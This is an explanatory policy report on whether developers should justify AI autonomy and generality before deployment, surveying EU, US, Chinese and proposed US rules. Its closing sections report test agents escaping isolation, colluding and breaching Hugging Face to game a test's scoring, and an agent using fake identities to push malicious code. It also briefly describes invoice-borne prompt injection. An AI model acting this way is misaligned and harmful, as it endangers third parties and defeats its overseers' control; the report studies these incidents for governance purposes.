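# Justifying and reviewing autonomy and generality in AI models before deployment

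## What are autonomy and generality, and what would it mean to justify them?

Developers have a good deal of choice over how autonomous and how general they make an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Autonomy is the extent to which they design the system to act without a person's involvement. Generality is the breadth of tasks a model can do, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. A modern chatbot has a lot of generality compared with a chess program, which has almost none. A chatbot has little autonomy if it only answers questions, and much more if it books flights with its owner's credit card without asking first.

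Both choices have mattered more since companies began building agents on top of large language models, the technology behind products such as ChatGPT. Here, an agent is a system built around one or more AI models that uses software tools to act in an environment, for example by opening web pages, running code, sending messages or moving money. The word has no agreed meaning. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems, Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out that even leading developers stress different things. OpenAI's definition emphasizes doing tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes the language model directing its own process and tool use.

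Under a justification requirement, a developer must show before deployment why a product needs a certain feature and why that feature's risk is acceptable. For autonomy and generality, the developer would have to explain why the product acts on its own and why it can do much more than the job requires.

### A hospital and its invoices

Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and wants AI to handle them. It is looking at three designs.

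Design A uses a narrow model that only extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank details from an invoice. A clerk checks the data and makes the payment.

Design B uses a general model that could also write letters or summarise contracts. It reads the invoice and drafts the payment, but a clerk must approve the draft before any money is sent.

Design C uses the same general model as Design B, but the system pays on its own. It can also use the web and write code, for example to look up an unfamiliar supplier or reconcile two spreadsheets that don't match.

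The hospital is invented, but Design C is plausible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists making payments among the direct actions that set agentic AI apart. Design C would save staff time, since approving 10,000 drafts a month at one minute each takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. But an invoice with a fraudster's bank details could be paid without anyone approving it.

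### Telling the terms apart

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy by what developers design an agent to do without its user. A developer can therefore change an agent's autonomy without changing its model, tools or environment, by deciding how often it must stop and ask the user. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a mediocre one that runs unattended on simple tasks.

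Their definition allows the "user" to be another AI agent, which matters for regulation. If a second AI system approved Design C's payments, Design C would have an involved user even though no person was involved in the payments. For a justification requirement, it makes more sense to count only people as users.

Autonomy also has an older meaning. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the leading AI textbook, held that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the research literature, finds that many authors still use this definition. By that standard, the model in Design B is arguably quite autonomous because it learned most of what it does from data, even though a clerk approves every payment.

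Reed and colleagues also distinguish goal autonomy (deciding what to achieve), which the human user keeps, from solution autonomy (deciding how to achieve it), which the agent gets. Design C does not decide whether the hospital pays its suppliers, but it chooses how to check them, which websites to consult and what code to run. Reed and colleagues attribute the unpredictability of agents to this freedom to choose how to reach a goal.

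Agency is a separate property. Feng and colleagues use the term for the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only an impetus to act. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but works through calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. At the hospital, web access and code-writing add agency, while permission to pay without approval adds autonomy. Design C adds both, though the hospital could have one without the other.

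Capability is how well a model performs a task, regardless of its autonomy or generality. A narrow model might read invoices better or worse than a general one, and the only way to find out is to test both.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, show how far these properties can come apart. They scored four systems from 0 to 5 on several scales, including these two:

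| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy but very different breadth. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four and narrower than either chatbot. These scores are subjective judgements rather than measurements, and both chatbots are old by now, but the comparison still shows that autonomy and breadth can vary separately.

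Their autonomy scale is flawed for present purposes because it mixes breadth into a score that is supposed to measure independence. It rises from a system that can do "a single automated task" to one that can do "a range" of them and then "the majority". Lassiter and Bent have a related complaint, that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. A scale based on what the user does mostly avoids both problems.

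### Five levels of autonomy

That is the scale Feng and colleagues propose. They name each level after the role left to the user:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent plan together and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks the user for advice and preferences along the way.
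- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that's all.

To show that the levels don't depend on capability, they take one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and run it through all five levels with the same model and tools. At Level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and offers summaries. At Level 5, the user makes the request and gets back a finished report with figures and code. The differences between the middle levels are subtler. For example, a Level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report's format, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

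Two of the hospital's designs are easy to place. Design A takes no actions, so it barely counts as an agent, and the clerk is plainly the operator. Design C is at Level 5 if the clerk can only watch it and switch it off, or Level 4 if it still brings unresolved cases to someone.

Design B is hard to classify. The clerk's job is to approve, which puts it at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, one step from the top. But Lassiter and Bent also reproduce a four-step scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, on which a system that suggests an action and proceeds only if a human approves has "low-action autonomy", the second-lowest step. Both readings are defensible. Feng and colleagues look at how much of the work the person has handed over, and the OECD looks at who triggers the action. A regulator would have to choose between the scales, because Design B needs nearly as much explaining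 as Design C on the first and very little on the second. It also matters whether the clerk reads the drafts. Feng and colleagues and Reed and colleagues both warn that approvers may end up rubber-stamping, which seems likely with 10,000 drafts a month.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces an output. A system is the model plus everything developers and customers put around it, including instructions, memory, tools, permissions, and the screen where a person says yes or no. Designs B and C share a model. The hospital's software supplier could turn one into the other without retraining it, by connecting a web browser and a place to run code, and lifting the block on payments.

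So a review of the model alone would miss most of what separates the two designs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same point with an AI financial adviser, which may only recommend trades or may execute transactions worth millions. They note that new tools, better reasoning and longer memory can each change what kind of agent a developer has, even if the base model stays the same, and they see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a third-party document stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They suggest that adding one tool that can manipulate a database may be enough to invalidate it.

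*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code (the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools) without running the agent. This is cheaper and safer than a live test. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but object that it can't capture how the agent and its user actually interact.

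Generality, by contrast, comes largely from training, although tools can widen the range of tasks a model completes. Designs B and C are about equally general.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that autonomy emerges in deployment from the model's behaviour, the product's design and the way the user supervises, rather than being a fixed property of a model or system. The evidence comes largely from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, its users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected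 jumps if capability alone were driving the change.

This evidence comes from one company's product, whose users are overwhelmingly writing software, and Anthropic itself calls the length of a stretch an imperfect proxy for autonomy. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they hadn't simply stopped supervising. Still, people using the same product with the same default settings granted it quite different amounts of autonomy.

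This is a problem for the view that the developer decides how much autonomy a model has, but it probably doesn't refute that view. Users can turn on automatic approval only because Anthropic built that option. A developer can't give reasons for what each user will do with a product, but it can give reasons for the product's maximum and default levels of autonomy.

It is less clear who counts as "the developer". Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which one company trains the model, one or more others adapt it for a particular use, and a professional user such as a bank (or here a hospital) deploys it. The first company knows the model's limitations and past failures but not how people will use it. The hospital knows its invoices but may know nothing about those failures. In Design C, the company that trained the model is best placed to defend its generality, while whoever connected it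 to the hospital's bank account should justify letting it make payments unsupervised.

### Need and safety

A justification covers two questions. The first, the necessity test, is whether a less risky design would serve the same purpose. The second is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer might answer the second with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

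The necessity test applies to each feature separately. A developer defending the general model in Design B might say that suppliers send invoices in hundreds of formats, some with a dispute buried in the covering email, and that the narrow model can't handle them. A reviewer could test that claim. To justify paying without approval, the developer could point to the clerk's 167 hours. Web access looks harder to defend, since paying a known supplier doesn't obviously require a browser, and the developer would need to say which invoices do.

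The safety questions are how often the system would pay the wrong party, how much money would be at stake, and whether the hospital could get it back. They also have to cover attacks such as prompt injection, in which a fraudster could hide instructions in an invoice to make the model change the bank details.

A feature can pass one part and fail the other. For example, web access limited to a government register of companies might be safe but pointless. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they discuss two possible exceptions. The first is work so complex that involving a person introduces errors the agent would have avoided, which is an argument about need. The second is an agent in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world, which is an argument about safety. The second exception doesn't apply to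 Design C, because its job is to send money to outside parties.

The result of the necessity test also depends heavily on how the developer words the purpose. If the purpose is to pay suppliers correctly and on time, Designs A and B are alternatives to Design C. If it is to pay suppliers without staff, Design C passes the test by definition, so the result is uninformative.

### Who has to prove what

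Under an ordinary rule, a company may release a product, and a regulator that objects must show what is wrong with it. A justification requirement moves that burden of proof to the developer. In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale propose a strong version in which high-risk AI models would be presumed unlawful until their developers justified them to a strict authority, for instance by showing that a model is not discriminatory or inaccurate. They admit that this may not look workable now, and suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest firms. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they call the idea "ex ante justification", meaning justification before the fact. Asking whether a model needs its autonomy or generality goes further than asking whether it is fair and accurate.

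An organisation can bear the burden of proof without needing permission to act. Reed and colleagues describe European data protection law, which requires an organisation to demonstrate its compliance but generally lets it begin processing data without prior approval. Most financial firms in the UK, by contrast, need a regulator's authorisation before they offer their services. A justification requirement for AI would combine the two approaches by requiring the developer to supply the proof before deployment.

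The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody knows how often Design C would pay a forged invoice, the ordinary rule lets the hospital switch it on, because no regulator can show that the rate is too high. A justification requirement would keep it off until the developer could show that the rate is low enough.

The main argument for the shift is that developers know more about their systems and can run the tests, while regulators, as Reed and colleagues explain, struggle to predict what an autonomous system might do. But the same paper also gives grounds for an objection, because the precise output of these systems is hard for anyone to predict, and the company that trained the model usually can't foresee each customer's setting. It may not know how its model would behave in a particular hospital's payment system. The requirement would then keep Design C out of use,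 even if it worked well, until somebody had run it on enough test invoices to show how it behaves.

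## What must developers show before release today?

As of December 2026, developers of the most powerful models have to publish or hand over a fair amount of evidence around the time of release. Almost all of it concerns how dangerous the model is and what they have done about the danger. Hardly any rules require them to explain why the model needs to act on its own or do so many things. Of the partial exceptions, the one closest to such a requirement is in a Chinese technical standard.

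Five regimes are already law, though one takes effect only in January 2027:

| Regime | What triggers it | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission, usually after the fact |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The public, plus a state office for some of it | Nobody |
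| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The public, plus a state regulator | Nobody |
| China's generative AI measures | A public service that could sway opinion | The internet regulator | The internet regulator, before launch |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Cyber skills above a classified threshold | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order |

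A training operation is one arithmetic step in training a model, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The count is a rough stand-in for capability and doesn't depend on how a customer sets the model up. Designs B and C at the hospital would have the same count because they share a model, even though only Design C pays people without human approval.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models (broadly, those that can do a wide range of distinct tasks) since August 2025. It places heavier duties on developers of models with systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will, though the developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

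The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. So under the Act, autonomy and generality only help decide whether a model gets the heavier duties, and the developer never has to justify them.

Those duties are to test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The developer must also keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request. This documentation covers the tasks the model is meant to perform and the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made".

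That phrase is the closest the Act comes to requiring a justification for these models. A determined regulator could treat generality as a key design choice and ask for the reasons behind it. But the phrase appears among details of the training process, and a developer could probably satisfy it by explaining why it chose a certain network architecture. The Act also does not provide for rejecting a model because its rationale is weak.

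The Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A signatory gives the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim version first. The report covers the model's capabilities and expected uses and how the developer assessed the risks. The developer must also explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and specify the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

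This is a real justification, and close to a safety case, but it covers only the safety half of a justification requirement, not the necessity half. The Code has developers examine autonomy, tool access and the degree of human oversight as sources of risk. For example, a developer whose agent works unsupervised would have to consider whether this makes a loss of control more likely. If the developer concluded that the risk was acceptable, it wouldn't have to show that a less autonomous version couldn't do the same job.

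The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

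The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will require human oversight once they take effect. Paying a hospital's suppliers isn't listed as a high-risk use.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A developer must publish a short report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments of each new model. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

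A list of intended uses helps reviewers, who can't judge whether a feature is needed without knowing what it is for. But developers of most chatbots could probably meet the duty to list uses by writing "answering questions, writing, coding and using software tools", and a purpose that broad would justify almost any feature.

SB 53's definition of an AI model, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but no duty depends on that level. Autonomy also comes up in the definition of catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A risk can meet this definition if the harm would come from a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, with no meaningful human oversight.

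Design C is far from causing a $1 billion loss. If the hospital's invoices average $5,000, its payments total $50 million a month, and a fraudster would have to steal every payment for 20 months to reach $1 billion. A flaw that cost 1,000 hospitals $1 million each at the same time would reach that total. Even then, the loss might not count, because the thief would arguably be the fraudster who tricked the model, not the model itself.

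Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the thinking behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. The aim is to gather evidence for later policy, and they call the law a first step. That's a reasonable defence of not yet requiring developers to show that autonomy is necessary, because a state that knows little about how agents fail would struggle to say which ones need it. But a law that never requires developers to justify autonomy won't produce much evidence about whether it's needed.

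The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No official can block a release under the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Even the ban addressed only danger and would not have required developers to show a need for the model.

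### China

China comes closest to requiring approval. Interim measures in force since August 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The measures don't apply to companies that use the technology only internally.

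This is officially a filing, but in practice a provider can't launch a public chatbot until the regulator accepts the filing. The burden is therefore on the provider, as it would be under a justification requirement.

What the provider has to show is mostly that the content is acceptable. A technical document known as TC260-003, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, sets out the tests:

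- Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
- They put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, drawn from a bank that covers 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should.

Many of the risks are political, starting with content that incites people to subvert the state. A national standard that builds on the document took effect in November 2025.

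TC260-003 also requires providers to demonstrate fully the necessity, applicability and safety of using generative AI in each field their service covers. On paper, this is a necessity test, which none of the Western regimes has. But providers only have to show that a field such as medicine needs generative AI, not that the AI needs to act alone there. Unlike the content tests, it also has no pass mark, so it's hard to know how seriously regulators take the answers.

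Applying it to the hospital would at least raise the question of why invoices need Design B's general model when Design A might be enough. But the measures wouldn't apply to the hospital's system, because it isn't a public service.

### The voluntary review in Washington

The US federal government has taken a much narrower approach. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

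The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get it early. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

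The order doesn't require developers to submit any argument with the model they hand over. Agencies look for only one kind of danger, so an agent that could run a company unattended for a month would fall outside the order if it was bad at hacking. The review can't block a release, because the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished on time. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also wouldn't disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before a briefing on 4 August (Semafor, *White House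 silent on public release of its AI framework*).

The framework was still confidential in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether a review took place. OpenAI nevertheless announced in June that it would take part, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

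Outsiders can't check whether the framework includes questions about autonomy. Semafor reported that it would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Since the order is about cyber skills, the framework is unlikely to include a question about whether a model needs its autonomy.

### The export restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic said that US export controls stopped access to two of its models on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Export controls are a separate body of federal law that limits the goods, software and technical knowledge that companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

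The government can evidently stop a frontier model at short notice without any law written for AI. But the export restrictions were a poor substitute for a review. Export controls generally depend on what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A developer could answer all of those questions without explaining why its model acts on its own. The News International gives no reason for imposing or lifting the restrictions, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had to show anything before they were lifted.

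### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has a bill that would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with several colleagues on 23 July 2026, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) announced. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts their developers in three tiers:

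- Every frontier developer would publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, covering its intended use, restrictions and any risk assessments.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a risk framework, hire an outside auditor and report to the government on risks from internal use.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also need a licensed outside organisation to keep assessing whether its risk controls are adequate.

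In the third tier, controls are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The developer would therefore have to be able to say what the model is good for, which SB 53 does not require.

But the test weighs the benefits and risks of the model as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without web access brings 100 units of benefit and 10 of risk, and that web access adds 1 unit of benefit and 20 of risk. The complete model passes easily, at 101 against 30, although web access fails on its own. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare the model with and without web access, which the bill doesn't require.

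Generality gets even less attention. The bill applies only to models "designed for generality of output" and doesn't mention generality again. Like SB 53, it lists autonomy among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe.

The bill takes some account of the system around the model. A developer must publish a new report if it makes a "substantial modification" that calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk, and adding a feature can count as one. A company that gave its own chatbot the power to make payments might have to report again. But the hospital's software supplier could turn Design B into Design C without reporting anything, because it didn't train the model and so isn't a frontier developer.

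The outside assessments would happen at least every six months, not before each release, so they wouldn't hold a model back. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees an advantage in having these organisations judge whether a company's framework is adequate, instead of Congress writing technical standards into law. That approach would probably stay relevant longer, but it also means the reviewer mostly examines how a company handles risk and may never look at why a product has a particular feature.

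Only an emergency order could stop a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", using California's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

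The Secretary could also issue a partial order that restricts a model's use for particular purposes or allows it only with certain safeguards, which in principle could include keeping a person in the loop. The government could therefore limit a model's autonomy under this bill, but it would first have to prove that the danger was imminent. A justification requirement would instead put the burden of proof on the developer.

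Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico obtained. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the bill would require developers to set up safety frameworks, publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically examine the companies and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

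The thresholds are again more than 50 people killed or severely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, even if it was sure of the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary orders the suspension and the developer can challenge it afterwards. The time spent persuading a judge could matter a great deal if a model is about to help someone attack a power grid. But a judge is also a check on a government that might suspend a model for political reasons.

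The draft would also bar any other federal agency or officer from acting alone to halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. Depending on the exact wording, that might rule out a repeat of the June export restrictions, which affected Anthropic itself.

An Anthropic spokesperson described the proposals as "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June, according to *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* in The Business Times. Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, but the thresholds for intervention are high, and an agent that emptied a few hundred hospital accounts would fall well short of them. None of the published accounts mentions a duty to explain a model's autonomy or generality.

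### Where the bills stand

Neither proposal is law. In September the FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could be part of a package ready for a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic wouldn't say how widely it had pitched its own draft. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International.

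The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December. The original bill would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act on the subjects it covers. Her version would override only less strict ones, so states could still try a justification requirement of their own.

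Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. From the description so far, developers would not have to show that they need to use recursive self-improvement.

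## Does autonomy add enough risk to need its own justification?

The case for making developers justify autonomy separately has three premises:

- Risk rises as people have fewer chances to stop an action.
- The developer chooses how much autonomy a system has.
- Whoever chooses a risk for other people should give reasons for it.

Together, the three premises would require the builder of Design C, the system that pays the hospital's invoices on its own, to explain why they removed the clerk. Showing that the underlying model reads invoices well wouldn't be enough. None of the premises is quite right as stated, though all three sound reasonable.

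### Fewer chances to stop an action

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users give an agent more control. They collected claims about agents from research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They grouped the claims by the value at stake, such as accuracy, efficiency or safety, and judged how the benefits and risks change as the agent takes over more of the work.

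One mechanism they describe is that errors build on each other. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and a task takes 100 steps. If nobody checks, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%. If a person checks every step and catches nine mistakes in ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 10%.

Mitchell and colleagues reason about what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does. They also list benefits that grow with autonomy, such as helping a blind person navigate busy staircases. An agent that stopped for approval at every stair would be no safer and much less useful. Removing human approval adds risk only where a person has the time and information to judge the action.

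"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that developers should stop short of "fully autonomous" agents, meaning those that can write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance, and that systems with some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. But its definition would not work well for a regulator, because it depends on how much of the program the model controls, not on whether a person can step in. Design C would no longer count as fully autonomous if it couldn't write code, even though it would still pay 10,000 invoices a month unsupervised.

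### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software, including an internal research model it never meant to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent two staff members into OpenAI to investigate, along with a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Mitchell and her co-authors worked there when they wrote their paper.)

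Between 11 and 13 July, the agents compromised part of Hugging Face's live systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test scored answers. The attack was also pointless, because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

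METR's account is fairly trustworthy, with some limits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

People did have chances to stop the agents before the attack:

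- In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the message board again. They advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, closed some of the gaps and resumed its tests on 7 July.

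OpenAI next detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed the warning signs and failed to act on them.

The number of chances to intervene matters less than whether anyone can use them. A person who receives an alert but doesn't understand it won't reduce the risk much.

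The breach shows that unsupervised agents can do real damage before their developer notices. It's unclear how much of that damage came from autonomy, because OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products and had trained the main model to be highly persistent. OpenAI says that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions can cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. That figure comes from the company's own test, designed after the incident, but if it's even roughly right, the setup around a model can greatly change the risk.

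### The AISI tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise run 122 times with seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against misuse for hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations.

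In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, about three days after the behaviour began.

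Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5. With AISI's totals, that allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

All seven models worked unsupervised with internet access, so autonomy can't explain the differences between them. The other five may have been better behaved, or they may not have been capable enough to try anything similar.

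The difference also appeared in later experiments. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the exercise from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% doesn't estimate how often the model would do this in ordinary use. It is more worrying that, according to AISI, the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unrelated to the test.

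AISI accepts that its own setup contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within bounds, and nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI, a government tester, now says its staff must "actively" justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these exercises. This requirement is small, and it covers a tool rather than autonomy.

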